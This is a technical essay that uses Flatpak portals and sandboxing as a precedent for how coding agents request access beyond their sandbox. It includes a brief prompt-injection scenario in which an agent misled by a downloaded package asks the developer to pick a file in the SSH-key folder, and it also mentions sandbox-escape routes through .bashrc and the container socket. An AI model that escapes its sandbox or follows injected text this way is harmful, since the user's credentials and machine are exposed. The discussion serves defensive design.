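# Flatpak portals as a precedent for mediated permission requests from sandboxed agents

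## Sandboxes, brokers and the access a coding agent needs

Flatpak packages Linux desktop applications and runs them in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on what a program can read, write or contact. Its original author is Alexander Larsson, and it dates from September 2015. Flathub, its main catalogue, had 3,760 applications in November 2026. When an application needs something from outside the sandbox, such as a photo in the user's home directory or a recording of the screen, it calls a portal, a service that runs outside the sandbox and covers one kind of resource. The portal usually lets the user decide, in a dialog that the application does not draw.

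Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now raise the same problem. They run commands on a developer's computer, and both can do so in a sandbox. Eventually a build or a test needs more access than the sandbox allows, and the agent has to ask for it. Flatpak's developers have dealt with similar requests for about ten years, so portals are an obvious precedent. It is less clear how far that precedent applies, because a photo editor opens files only occasionally, while an agent may run hundreds of commands in response to one message.

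### What a sandbox takes away

On an ordinary Linux system, access rights belong to user accounts, not programs. A text editor, game or build script gets the same rights as the person who starts it. It can read every file the account can read and connect to any server the machine can reach. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation for one Linux sandboxing mechanism, calls these ambient rights.

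File permissions are of little use here, because they only separate one account from another. An older manual for npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, warns that npm's configuration files can hold credentials, and that npm ignores such a file unless only the owner's account can read and write it. This keeps out a colleague with a login on the same machine, but it doesn't stop a malicious package the owner has just installed, because the package runs under the owner's account.

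A sandbox removes some of these rights. With Landlock, a process tells the kernel which kinds of action to restrict and gives it rules that allow specific actions, such as reading and executing files under one directory or connecting to one port. The kernel then refuses any action of those kinds that no rule allows. Every process that the restricted one starts inherits the limits, which matters for coding agents because a single test command can start many processes. Landlock can only remove access, so a rule that allows reading a file has no effect if the user could not already read it.

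Once a Landlock sandbox's limits are in force, the process inside can add to them but cannot remove them. If the process turns out to need the contents of another directory, either someone has to restart it under wider rules or a program outside the sandbox has to fetch them for it.

### How Flatpak builds its sandbox

Flatpak uses bubblewrap, a tool that works without administrator rights. Bubblewrap gives a program an empty file system, to which the caller adds directories as either writable or read-only. It can also hide all other processes and replace the network with a loopback interface that reaches nothing outside the sandbox. The Bubblewrap README states that the protection depends entirely on the arguments the calling program chooses, so the tool is not a ready-made sandbox.

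Flatpak's sandbox is strict by default. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, an application can access only its own files, the runtime (the shared libraries it depends on) and a couple of private directories, and it can write only to those directories. It has no access to the network, to processes outside the sandbox, or to devices other than harmless ones such as /dev/null. *The flatpak security model*, the first post in a series from the GNOME desktop project, adds that Flatpak also blocks risky system calls, the requests a program makes directly to the kernel.

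An isolated application still needs a way to communicate with other programs. Linux desktop programs exchange messages over D-Bus, a message bus on which each service has a name that other programs use to address it. The Libre News' *Actually, what is a Freedesktop Portal?* compares it to a university bulletin board, where anyone can post or read a note. Such open access would defeat the sandbox, because a program with a plain connection to D-Bus can get systemd, the Linux service manager, to execute commands for it, as the Bubblewrap README points out. Flatpak therefore puts a filtering proxy between the application and the bus. GNOME's *Flatpak in detail, part 3* explains that the proxy passes messages only to the portals, which every application may contact, and to services named in the application's package.

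### Static permissions, runtime grants and brokers

Few applications can do their job in a sandbox this bare, and Flatpak has two ways of opening it up.

Flatpak's older mechanism is the static permission, which the packager declares in the application's manifest and which applies from the first launch without prompting the user. GNOME's *The flatpak security model* (2017) says that an application gets everything its manifest requests once the user installs it, unless the user overrides the list. File access can range from all the user's files to one read-only directory, while network access is all or nothing. *Overview of Flatpak's Permission Models*, by TheEvilSkeleton, notes that these permissions take effect when the process starts, so withdrawing one from a running application has no effect until the user restarts it.

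A runtime grant is access that a program receives while it runs, in response to a specific request. TheEvilSkeleton demonstrates one with an application called Decoder. When Decoder requests camera access, a prompt appears and the user refuses. The user then turns the camera on in the system settings, and Decoder gets a picture. Turning it off again stops the picture while Decoder is still running. Grant by selection is a runtime grant without a yes-or-no question. The user picks a file in a dialog, and the application receives that file.

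Runtime grants look better than static permissions on nearly every count, but they require more of the program. A program with a static permission simply opens the file, while one that needs a runtime grant has to call the portal or rely on a toolkit that does. There is also a technical limit. In a comment on another of the GNOME posts, a reader objected that Flatpak resembled the old Android scheme, in which users had to accept every permission at installation. The reply was that this was true of static permissions but not of portals, and that ideally everything would be dynamic, but some things, such as network access, have to be set when the process starts. This hardly matters for a photo editor, but it does for an agent that discovers halfway through a job that it needs to download something.

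Granting access at runtime requires a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that receives requests from inside it and decides, or lets the user decide, what to grant. On the Linux desktop, portals are the brokers. The application sends its request over D-Bus to a service, xdg-desktop-portal. The service has no windows of its own, so when the user has to choose something, it calls a component specific to the desktop environment to show the dialog. If the user agrees, the portal returns the requested resource, such as a file or video stream.

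Letting untrusted programs talk to a privileged service is a risk in itself, and GNOME gives three grounds on which a portal can count as safe:

- It reveals only what the application could find out anyway. A portal that reports whether the machine is online falls under this heading.
- The user sees the operation and can cancel it. When an application wants to open a web link, the user chooses the program that will open it, or closes the dialog if it came out of nowhere.
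- The portal can reliably tell which application is calling and keeps rules for each one, as with access to the user's location.

Identifying the requesting app to the user is harder to carry over to coding agents. A user can infer a good deal from knowing that a request comes from Decoder, but very little from knowing that it comes from the coding agent, because the agent might be running almost anything.

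Portals have spread well beyond Flatpak. Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals*, from a competing Linux packaging system, describes them as a common desktop standard that unsandboxed programs also use. XDG Desktop Portal's *API Reference* lists 30 interfaces, including Camera, Location, Screenshot, Usb and Wallpaper. None of them grants a network connection or access to a service that runs containers, both of which developers' tools regularly need.

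A broker can work without involving a person. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for agents running on its own servers. All outgoing network traffic passes through a proxy that checks each destination against a list. Passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox. The agent's commands contain placeholders, which the proxy replaces with the real values only when the request is going to an approved address.

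### How a coding agent runs commands

A language model produces text and relies on the software around it, called the harness, to execute anything. Xu and colleagues explain that when people say a model "uses a tool", the model has only proposed a call, which the harness has to carry out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps Codex repeats to handle a request. The harness sends the model the user's request with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a proposed tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness runs any proposed call, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message.

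On a developer's own machine, the harness is an ordinary program that the developer started, so it has the developer's ambient rights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command the user could. The limits on it come from what the harness does between the model proposing an action and the action running. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user before file edits and shell commands. In Auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky.

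The sandbox is a separate layer. In Claude Code it is off until the user turns it on, and on Linux it relies on bubblewrap, which Flatpak also uses. Anthropic states that the sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that users connect to an agent) must provide their own protection.

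Like a portal, a harness runs outside the sandbox with full rights, so it can act as the broker. In a desktop application, though, a programmer wrote the call to the portal in advance, for a known purpose. Codex instead adds a passage to the prompt that describes the sandbox and explains when to ask the user for permission to run a command. Whether the model then generates an escalation request, which asks for more access than the sandbox allows by default, depends on that passage and the rest of the model's context, including files and command output that strangers may have written.

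### A sample task

The following job is invented, to give the different designs something common to work on. A developer has a project for Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and tells an agent to upgrade one library and make the tests pass. The agent needs to:

1. read and write about 60 files in the project;
2. download packages from the package registry;
3. write to the package cache in the home directory;
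4. read a configuration file that holds an access token;
5. read a sibling repository, where the team has already done the same upgrade;
6. reach the socket of the container daemon, the background service that starts containers, because the tests use a database in a container;
7. push a branch to GitHub.

One grant for the project directory covers the agent's first need, access to the project's files, and spares the user 60 separate permission requests. The package cache is slightly harder to cover because npm keeps it by default in `.npm` in the user's home directory, outside the project. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and Anthropic lists npm among the tools that may need to write elsewhere. The sibling repository is also outside the project, but the agent only needs to read it.

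Needs 2 and 4 are riskier together than separately. npm's current documentation describes a per-user file, .npmrc, that can contain an authentication token. A program that can read the token cannot send it anywhere without a network connection, and it has less to steal if it cannot read the token. The upgrade requires both, and it also involves running the tests, which execute the new version of the library, code that neither the developer nor the agent wrote. Only npm needs the token, but it runs in the same sandbox as everything else, so a plain file permission that lets npm read the token lets every other program in the sandbox read it too.

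The container socket is a single file, but access to it can give control of the machine. The daemon runs with root (full administrator) privileges by default, and Docker, which makes the best-known daemon, warns that only trusted users should control it. GNOME gives a one-line command that uses the socket to open a root shell on the host. If a request for socket access reads "Allow the tests to use the database?", a developer who agrees could unknowingly give the agent root access to the host.

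Pushing a branch requires a network connection and a credential, and it changes data on someone else's server. Claude Code can undo file edits from saved copies, but Anthropic notes that it cannot undo actions on remote systems this way. The obvious network rule, allowing access to github.com, is also too broad because it covers every repository the credential can reach, including ones unrelated to the job.

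### Five questions

Five questions bring out how one design for handling such requests differs from another.

1. Who starts the request? It may be the application's code, the model, the user, or the operating system when it notices a blocked access.
2. Who draws the question? A program that words its own permission dialog can word it misleadingly. Portal dialogs come from the desktop. A terminal agent's harness prints its questions in the same window as the model's text.
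3. How wide is the grant? It can cover one file, a directory, a network host, one exact command or a whole family of commands.
4. How long does it last? Portals keep earlier decisions in a database, the permission store, and GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) explains why: having to answer the same question over and over is about the worst thing a user can face. The same post says that people tend to dismiss direct permission questions without much thought, an early description of what others call consent fatigue. A long-lived grant spares the user questions, but it also outlives the reason for it.
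5. What enforces it? The kernel can, and then the limit holds for every process a command starts. A harness can also compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, which is easier to set up and easier to miss with. Anthropic gives the example of a rule about docker commands, which does not match a script that calls docker internally.

All five questions have simple answers for Decoder's camera request. The application starts the request, the desktop draws the prompt, and the grant covers the camera and lasts until the user revokes it in the settings. The sandbox enforces the grant, since Flatpak gives the application no direct access to the camera.

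## Opening a file through the file chooser and document portals

Opening a file in a Flatpak application involves two portals. The file chooser portal shows a dialog where the user picks a file. The document portal then makes that file visible inside the sandbox. The application cannot access anything else in the folder, and the user never has to answer a question about permissions.

### From the Open button to a file

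When a user clicks Open in a sandboxed photo editor, the editor, or more often the toolkit that supplied the button, calls the OpenFile method over D-Bus. The call contains a title for the dialog, an identifier for the editor's window and a list of options. Flatpak's *File Chooser* documents that the method returns only a handle for the request. The result arrives later in a Response signal, since the user may take a while to find the file. According to Flatpak's *Portal API Reference*, a program that has no suitable window can still make the call by passing an empty string in place of the window identifier.

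The call reaches xdg-desktop-portal, which its developers call the frontend. It identifies the calling application and leaves the dialog to the desktop's own component, the backend. According to Flatpak's *For Desktop Developers*, the frontend also checks access and registers files. One reason for the split is to make dialogs look native. According to the project's README, Flatpak's *xdg desktop portal*, the split is also for security, because Flatpak's D-Bus proxy cannot separate two services that share a connection to the bus. An application allowed to talk to one can also talk to the other, so the frontend keeps the services meant for sandboxed applications on their own connection.

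Because the backend runs outside the sandbox, its dialog can show every folder in the user's home directory, even though the editor cannot see any of them. Under the backend interface described in Flatpak's *File Chooser* documentation, the application supplies the dialog's title and can set the text on the accept button, filter the list by file type and suggest a starting folder. It can suggest a file name in a save dialog, but it cannot name a file to open.

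If the user cancels, the editor gets a response code and no file. If the user picks `holiday.jpg`, the backend returns the file's address and a flag for write access, which is off by default. In a code review at KDE, a developer pointed out that users could therefore open a file, change it and then be unable to save. The developer suggested either making every file writable or offering a choice in the dialog. Another participant objected that the choice would expose an implementation detail to users.

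The frontend then registers the file with the document portal, and the editor receives a path such as `/run/user/1000/doc/4f0c2a91/holiday.jpg`.

### What the document portal keeps track of

This path is in a FUSE filesystem. FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace) is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program supply the contents of a directory. When the editor opens the path, the kernel passes the operation to the document portal, which carries it out on the real file if the editor has permission. The editor needs no special code, because it opens and reads the path as usual.

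In the example, 1000 is the user's account number and `4f0c2a91` is the document identifier. The portal's source code, by Larsson and Figuière (2018), generates this identifier at random and tries again if another document already has it. Flatpak's *Documents & FUSE* instead describes the identifier as derived from the file's inode number, which identifies the file within its file system. The discrepancy matters little because security doesn't depend on keeping the identifier secret. The portal's filesystem has a separate folder for each application, and GNOME notes that Flatpak places only an application's own folder in its sandbox. An editor that guessed the identifier of another application's document would find nothing at that path.

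The portal records which applications have access to each document and what each may do with it. Flatpak's *Document portal* lists four rights. Read and write have their usual meaning. The grant right lets an application give other applications access, but the code allows it to pass on only rights it holds itself. The delete right lets an application remove the document from the portal's records without affecting the file itself.

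An application can also register a file without a dialog, but only if it proves that it can already open the file by passing the portal an open file descriptor. The portal then records the path and the device and inode numbers of the parent folder. Larsson and Figuière explain in a comment that without these numbers, the caller could later replace a parent folder with a link and make the portal read some other file.

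According to another comment in the code, an application may revoke its own rights to a document, but in the copy that Debian hosts, the condition below the comment rejects the call. An editor that has finished with a photo and tries to drop its access gets the error "Not enough permissions".

### Why picking a file counts as consent

The idea is older than Flatpak and comes from capability systems, in which a program can use an object if and only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. In such a system, a trusted program called a powerbox shows the file dialog with the user's full authority and gives the application a reference to whatever the user picks. CapDesk, an experimental desktop from the early 2000s, and Plash, which sandboxed ordinary Linux programs, both worked this way. *Fwd* (Miller, 2010) is a forwarded message in which Tyler Close described CapDesk's powerbox as a pop-up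 window like a file dialog and proposed a lighter one for web browsers. A catalogue of capability projects, *awesome ocap*, classes Flatpak's file chooser as "powerbox-like".

*User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* (Yee, 2002) turned this line of thought into ten design principles, which Weinhold (2007) lists in lecture slides of the same title. Four of them matter here. Explicit authorization means that a program gets access only through an action that the user understands as granting that access. A trusted path is a channel between the user and the system that other programs cannot fake. Visibility means that users can see what access they have given, and revocability means that they can take it back. The file chooser does well on explicit authorization, reasonably well on the trusted path, and poorly on visibility and revocability.

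A later article, *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004), makes the clearest argument for selection over prompts by contrasting two strategies. In security by admonition, the system warns or asks when a program tries something that might be unwelcome. The system doesn't know what the user wants, so it sometimes asks needlessly and sometimes fails to ask. In security by designation, the program starts with very little access, and the user's command grants any further access it needs. For example, people who attach a file to an email don't have to separately allow the recipient to read it.

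Yee applied this to files in a design that closely resembles the portals. Applications would start with access only to their own program files and some scratch space. The file dialog would return a handle to the chosen file, whereas existing dialogs return a name that the application opens using its own unrestricted access. The user would see no difference. Flatpak returns a path instead of a handle, which lets existing programs open the file without changes but causes many of Flatpak's practical problems.

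Yee preferred designation because the user begins the exchange and so knows why the program should have access. When the program begins it with a prompt, the user may lack the context to decide. Yee also accepted that designation would not always work. Search tools and disk utilities need access to the whole disk, and sometimes the system cannot observe the action that expressed the user's wish, or cannot trust other software's reports of it.

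*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the principle from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. It uses access control gadgets, which are buttons that belong to the system but appear inside an application. Clicking the camera gadget gives the application permission to take a picture and also takes it. Applications cannot draw over a gadget, and the system activates it only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that it can't appear under a finger that is already moving to tap. Permission can last for one use, for one session or permanently.

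The researchers built a prototype and found in a security analysis that it would prevent a large share of known vulnerabilities involving users' resources. They also reviewed Android applications and found that developers could mostly manage with gadgets that allowed only slight changes in appearance. In two user studies, with 139 and 186 participants, user-driven access control matched people's expectations better than existing systems did. For example, participants expected the clipboard's contents to stay private until they pasted them, but the systems of the time let any application read the clipboard.

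These results support selection as a way of finding out what a user wants to share, but they don't show that sharing is safe. Roesner and colleagues excluded from their threat model applications that receive data legitimately and then send it elsewhere. They also gave every application network access by default, because they thought judging whether a network connection is safe was too much to ask of most users.

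### Changed paths, lost executable bits and neighbouring files

Many complaints about the document portal come from developers whose programs rely on a file's original path. Bubke (2017) reports in *Wrong file handle from flatpak file dialog* that opening `/home/username/testproject/testproject.pro` returned `/run/user/1001/doc/3b985a78/testproject.pro`, although the sandbox already had access to the host's files. The document portal now has a flag that skips the export when the application can already access the file.

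Users see these paths too. Firefox displayed one in its settings after the user had chosen a download folder. In *Choosing download directory over FileChooser portal doesn't display real path*, jgrulich thought this might make people believe it was not the folder they had picked. Firefox 129 fixed this with a new portal call that looks up a document's real path. Knowing the real path doesn't let the application open it, so file operations still have to go through the portal. *How to have persistent Unix File Descriptors between sandbox and host?*, a forum thread from when the call was new, still recommended broad static permissions as the easiest solution, because older systems lacked the call.

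Snapcraft also lists a fault that makes files lose their executable bit when they pass through the portal. The loss is harmless for a photo but serious for a folder of build scripts, because Linux won't run a script directly without that bit.

Some files depend on others. A video may have its subtitles in a separate file, and a CAD assembly refers to drawings of its parts, which may refer to further drawings. The program has to read one file before it can determine that it needs the next, and a dialog that grants access to a single file doesn't give it the others. GNOME's *Neighboring Files and Folders* contains mockups of a dialog that would offer related files along with the chosen one, but according to a note on the page, GNOME has not adopted the proposal.

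For now, users can solve the problem of neighbouring files by picking a folder. Version 1.7.0 of the portal software added the export of folders, and version 1.7.1 added an option to choose them in the dialog (Flatpak, *Releases*). jgrulich (2020) added the option to KDE in *FileChooser portal*. A folder grant also covers anything anyone puts in the folder later.

Folder grants still confuse developers. *Permanently punching through Flatpak Sandbox (how do you get "dynamic" read/write access?)* describes a program for managing game modifications whose developer wanted users to choose two folders at first launch. The grant was in force and would survive restarts, but the returned path seemed unusable, and the grant didn't appear in Flatseal, a tool for inspecting Flatpak permissions that shows only static ones. The developer concluded that access had been lost and considered requesting the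 entire file system.

### Grants that never expire

gentoo-root (2024), in *Once a file is opened with FileChooser, the permissions remain permanently*, reported that sending one file through Telegram gives Telegram lasting access to it. The grant covers later versions of the file as well. The portal also goes on listing the names of files that no longer exist, so someone with a few seconds at the keyboard could learn what a user had sent, even after the user had deleted both the files and the chat.

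Others in the discussion defended permanent access. Text editors show lists of recent files, and many programs reopen the previous session's documents when they start. One developer argued that existing programs assume lasting access and would break without it. The same developer added that few programs would use an option for shorter grants, because most call their toolkit's file dialog and don't call the portal directly. gentoo-root replied that a program like Telegram needs a file only once and currently has no way to ask for anything less than permanent access. In October 2024 Sebastian Wick, one of the maintainers, called permanent access a design decision that applications and users rely on, and invited anyone with a plan for changing it to start a discussion.

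gentoo-root has the better of the argument about what users understand. The dialog looks like any other Open dialog, and people do not normally expect that sending a photo gives the program a standing right to whatever is later saved under that name. The defenders are right about compatibility, though, and compatibility has decided the matter so far.

The document portal can make shorter grants. A reply in *Flatpak pdf reader has access to all previously opened files* explains that when a user double-clicks a file in the file manager, the app can access it only until the session restarts. The file chooser always requests a persistent grant, so how long a reader can access a PDF can depend on how the user opened it.

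Revoking access is awkward. The person who started that thread had looked in `/run/user/1000/doc`, found every PDF they had ever opened in Okular, and tried to withdraw access by deleting the files there. This erased the originals, half a dozen of which survived only in a backup. The command that resets an application's permissions does not work properly for documents, and `flatpak document-unexport`, which does, takes one file at a time. On Fedora's forum, in *Permission for individual files appearing in Flatpak permissions?*, a user posted a small script that runs `document-unexport` on every entry, since the list grows long and fills with dead files. GNOME's *List document-portal directories permissions in "Applications"* proposes a settings page that would list an application's folders and files with a button to forget them.

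A bug caused the opposite problem, making grants that should have lasted stop working after a reboot. In *Persisting recent file access across reboots in a Flatpak sandbox*, the developer of a text editor described recent-file lists that were empty whenever users restarted their computers. The permission store still held the permissions, but the paths under `/run/user/1000/doc` no longer led to the files. The likely cause is that the older code identified a document partly by its disk's device number, which Linux can change at the next start.

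The release notes in NewReleases' *github flatpak/xdg-desktop-portal 1.21.2* include a fix that Wick (2026), in *Flatpak and Portals*, listed among the new work shortly before the stable version 1.22.0. Version 1.22.0 reached Fedora 44 on 10 June 2026, according to Red Hat's bug tracker. Wick also says the project would still like to improve the document portal.

### The sample task through a file dialog

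If the coding agent from the sample task were an ordinary Flatpak application with no static permissions, it would have to get its files through these two portals.

The developer could share the project's 60 files by picking the project folder in one dialog. The agent would then work on the project under a path in `/run/user/1000/doc`. That path would appear in error messages, and tools that save absolute paths in configuration files would save ones that are wrong for everyone else. If the fault that Snapcraft describes is still present, the test runner might not start, because npm installs such tools in the project as executable scripts.

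The sibling repository is the best match for the file chooser. The developer knows where it is, and the agent only needs to read it, so the portal can leave the write flag off. A relative path such as `../other-project` would still fail, because the two folders would no longer be next to each other inside the sandbox.

The package cache and the file with the access token are both in the home directory, where npm looks for them. The developer could pick them in the chooser, but the agent would then have to point npm to the new paths. The token file is the more serious problem, because a chooser grant would expose the token to the whole sandbox, just as a plain file permission does. The grant is also permanent and covers later versions of the file, so replacing a leaked token in the same file would expose the new token too.

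The container socket cannot pass through the portal because the code accepts only regular files and folders. Downloading packages and pushing a branch require a network connection, which a user cannot select in a file chooser.

### When the agent knows the file and the user doesn't

The application always starts a file chooser request, since it makes the D-Bus call. In a photo editor, the call follows a click on Open by someone who already has a photo in mind. An agent may instead conclude from an error message that it needs a file, and open a dialog asking for one the developer has never heard of.

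The dialog has no field for naming that file, so the agent would have to describe it in the title or in the conversation, and the developer would have to find it. The developer would then be following the agent's instruction instead of making their own choice, so selecting the file would amount to clicking Allow but take longer. Preselecting the file would save the effort, but it would turn the dialog into the yes-or-no question that portals try to avoid.

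The file dialog would still give some protection, because the developer sees the file's real name and location, which a sentence in a chat window may leave out, and can choose a narrower folder than the one suggested. A file dialog is also hard to complete by reflex. But the application controls the title, the accept button's label and the starting folder. An agent misled by text in a downloaded package could ask the developer to "select the test configuration" and open the dialog in the folder where they keep their SSH keys. Roesner and colleagues restricted the wording of their gadgets because a malicious application could otherwise disguise a button that shares the user's location as something else. Letting the application choose the wording is riskier when a model writes the title during the job than in a photo editor, where the risk is small.

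To find an act of designation, Yee suggests that designers ask how the user specified an action, rather than whether it is acceptable, and trace the action back to its origin. For an agent, the origin is the developer's instruction and the place where they started the agent. In the sample task, these identify the project, and the sibling repository if the developer mentioned it, but not the cache, the token or the socket. The developer wanted the tests to pass and may not know that this involves a container.

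So granting access by selection still works for things the user would name when describing the job. For everything else, the agent has to ask the user, and a file dialog is a poor way to do that.

### Choosing the project folder once

The file chooser therefore suits an agent best at the start of a job, when the developer picks the project folder during setup and has context that they lack halfway through. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a study of Android applications, offers some support. It recommends authorizing background access separately from access that follows a user's click, and suggests that launch may be the most effective time to authorize background access. Much of an agent's work resembles background access, since it opens files while the developer is doing something else.

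Starting an agent in a particular directory already works somewhat like this, because Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the working directory. But people start programs from wherever their terminal happens to be. Someone who starts an agent in their home directory gives it access to everything there, probably without meaning to. An explicit choice of folder would show the developer the scope of access and let them add the sibling repository as read-only in the same step.

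An agent's harness can also avoid most of the document portal's faults. Flatpak needs FUSE because it has to add files to a sandbox that is already running. A harness starts a new process for each command, so it can place the chosen folder in the next command's sandbox at its real path, with executable bits intact. The dialog can also run in a terminal. ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal* describes portty, a file chooser backend that does this and can queue files the user selects before an application asks for them.

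It would be better for the harness, rather than a command inside the sandbox, to make the request. For programs on the host, XDG Desktop Portal normally identifies the application from the name of its cgroup, a kernel-managed group of related processes. An agent that the developer starts from a shell may share the terminal's cgroup, so a portal could attribute the agent's request to the terminal.

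The harness should also keep an open descriptor for the permitted folder, not just its path. In *String processing errors* (2026), a discussion of file access for language models, one participant gives the example of a rule that allows everything in `/data` and a model that asks for `/data/../etc/passwd`, which starts with the permitted folder but leads out of it. A reply recommends opening the folder once and having the kernel resolve every later path beneath that descriptor, so that a path leading outside fails however it is written.

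Access to a folder is still a broad permission. The folder may contain passwords for a test server, and an agent that can write to the project can change scripts that the developer will later run outside the sandbox. Making the access short-lived limits only part of this damage, but it is easy to do. The case for permanent access in Flatpak is that recent-file lists need it and thousands of existing programs expect it. Neither reason applies to an upgrade job, so its access to the project and the sibling repository can end when the job does.

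## Standing permissions for files, devices and the network

The file chooser only helps when an application calls it. Many Flatpak applications instead declare static permissions that cover the whole home directory, every device or the entire network, and they keep this access for as long as they stay installed. Some developers are careless, but the other reasons are mostly technical. The program may be older than the portals, it may need something no portal provides, or some users' desktops may lack the portal it needs.

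### What the common permissions open

With `filesystem=home`, an application can read and change nearly everything in the user's home directory. Flatpak's documentation lists two exceptions: the private data of other Flatpak applications and the directory that holds the user's own Flatpak installation and settings. The application can access SSH keys, npm's token file and `.bashrc`, a list of commands that the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. An application that adds a line to `.bashrc` escapes the sandbox, because the shell runs that line with all the user's rights.

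`filesystem=host` adds most of the remaining file system, including external drives. It leaves out some system directories, such as `/root` and `/boot`, and the limits of the user's account still apply.

`device=all` gives an app access to every device in `/dev` except shared memory. A video-calling program may have this permission because it needs the webcam, but the permission also covers disc drives, game controllers and anything plugged into a USB port.

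`share=network` lets an application connect to any server on the internet, to printers and routers on the local network, and to other programs on the same machine that accept connections. Flatpak's documentation lists it as a standard permission, and Flathub's *Requirements* allows packagers to use standard permissions freely, though they must justify broad access to files and devices.

### How many applications hold them

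Linux Journal's *When Flatpak's Sandbox Cracks* reports that nearly 42% of Flatpak applications override or misconfigure their isolation. The article names no study, but the number matches one in *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022), a paper from North Carolina State University. The paper compared 283 applications available both on Flathub and in the Snap Store, which distributes a rival package format, using packages collected in September 2020. Among the Flatpak versions, 14.1% requested access to the home directory and 27.6% to the host's files. The paper concluded that these applications, 41.7% of the sample, could escape the sandbox by writing to a file like `.bashrc`. Read-only access would have prevented this, but only four applications in the sample asked for it.

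Linux Journal's wording goes further than the count supports. Dunlap and colleagues counted a permission, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since a file manager or backup program may be correctly configured with access to all files. The sample also excludes applications that exist only on Flathub. On the other hand, the count omits some known weaknesses. For example, programs that use X11, the older Linux display system, can read what the user types into other windows. This doesn't happen between applications on Wayland, its replacement, so the researchers did not treat access to X11 as an escape.

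Flathub had 919 applications at the time of the 2020 count and has about four times as many now. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for the larger catalogue, so the 42% figure may be too high or too low today.

The study also found some signs of improvement. When the researchers looked again ten months later, about 30% of the applications had changed their permissions, and roughly nine in ten of the distinct permissions added to Flatpak packages were narrow. The packager of Signal, a messaging application, had replaced access to the whole home directory with access to particular folders in it.

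Snap did much better at preventing sandbox escapes. Only 9.9% of the Snap versions could run unconfined, and those had special approval. Snap's permission for the home directory excludes hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, so it does not cover `.bashrc`. Snap can exclude them because it uses AppArmor, a kernel mechanism that checks each file's path, whereas Flatpak makes whole directories visible inside the sandbox. The same exception would keep a coding agent away from `.npmrc` and the usual folder for SSH keys, even if a developer gave it access to the rest of the home directory.

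### Why packagers choose them

The person who packages an application for Flathub is often not its developer. A packager who isn't the developer can edit the manifest but cannot, in practice, make the program call a portal. The toolkits GTK3 and Qt5 call the file chooser for the program, but other frameworks took longer to do this. Dunlap and colleagues point to Electron, which Slack and many other desktop programs use. Developers had been discussing a suitable file picker for it for five years.

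If a program doesn't use the portal, a packager who denies it access to the user's files can make ordinary tasks harder. The password manager NordPass didn't use the portal, and its Flatpak version had no access to the user's files. When users tried to import passwords, the file dialog showed only the inside of the sandbox, so they had to move the file there by hand.

A packager also writes one manifest for all users. Flatpak has names for common folders, such as Music and Downloads, and finds them on each computer. It has no name for the folder where each user keeps code or games, and it does not expand variables in permissions. If users may keep such files anywhere in the home directory, the only static permission that works for everyone is `filesystem=home`.

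In the forum thread *Why is full $HOME access default?*, one user suggested giving applications access only to the configuration files they need. Another participant replied that many applications do not work without full access, and that Flathub faces a catch-22 because people will not use Flatpak if its applications keep breaking.

Dunlap and colleagues tried to measure how often packagers set the wrong permissions. They took the applications whose Flatpak and Snap versions differed on file or network access, and had an expert try both versions. If the expert found no use for a permission, they removed it and tested the program again. Of the 32 applications that differed on file access, 10 Flatpak versions had too little and 2 had too much. Of the 51 that differed on network access, 9 Flatpak versions had too little and 5 had too much. Snap packages tended to have too much access, and 37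 had network access they did not need.

So Flatpak's packagers were more likely to leave out a needed permission than to add a useless one. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the test counted file access of any breadth as justified if the program used a single file. A program that needed one folder but had access to the entire home directory would pass. The method also misses any mistake that both packages share.

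### USB devices and old desktops

A USB portal now exists, but applications cannot yet rely on it. The packager lists the kinds of device that the application may see, by manufacturer, model or type. The packager of a scanning program could list only scanners, which would hide the user's security key from the program. To use a listed device, the program sends a request to the portal, which prompts the user unless they have already agreed. The program then receives a file descriptor for that one device.

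The prompt lets the user confirm that they want to scan something now, while the list prevents the program from requesting access to devices unrelated to scanning. A coding agent's harness could handle network hosts the same way. The project's owner would list the hosts the job might need, and the agent could request access to those but not to an unlisted address it found in a downloaded file.

Many computers run versions of the desktop software that lack the USB portal. Wick explained in 2026 that removing `device=all` would break the application on those computers. Packagers therefore kept the broad permission for everyone, including users whose desktops had the portal.

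Flatpak 1.17.0 introduced conditional permissions to deal with this. `--device-if=all:!has-usb-portal` grants access to all devices only if the USB portal is missing, while on newer systems the application has to ask. The exclamation mark negates the condition, according to Flatpak's manual page. Wick's slide omits it, which would reverse the rule.

Flathub is stricter than Flatpak and allows only three conditional permissions, according to *Flatpak builder lint*, the documentation for its automatic checks. One grants access to USB devices, rather than all devices, when the portal is missing. The other two replace `device=all` with narrower access to USB or input devices on versions of Flatpak that support it. Packagers have to wait until Flathub's build servers run a recent enough version.

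A conditional permission is a compromise, since people with the oldest software get the weakest sandbox without being told. It does at least keep support for old desktops from weakening the sandbox on new ones. Coding agents should rarely need conditional permissions, because the program that asks for access and the program that grants it both belong to the harness and can be updated together, whereas a Flatpak application has to work with whatever desktop the user has.

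### Speakers and microphones

An application that plays sound usually holds `socket=pulseaudio`, named after the older Linux sound server. This permission also covers the microphone, so a music player can record the room. Flatpak lists it as a standard permission but notes that it can be sensitive.

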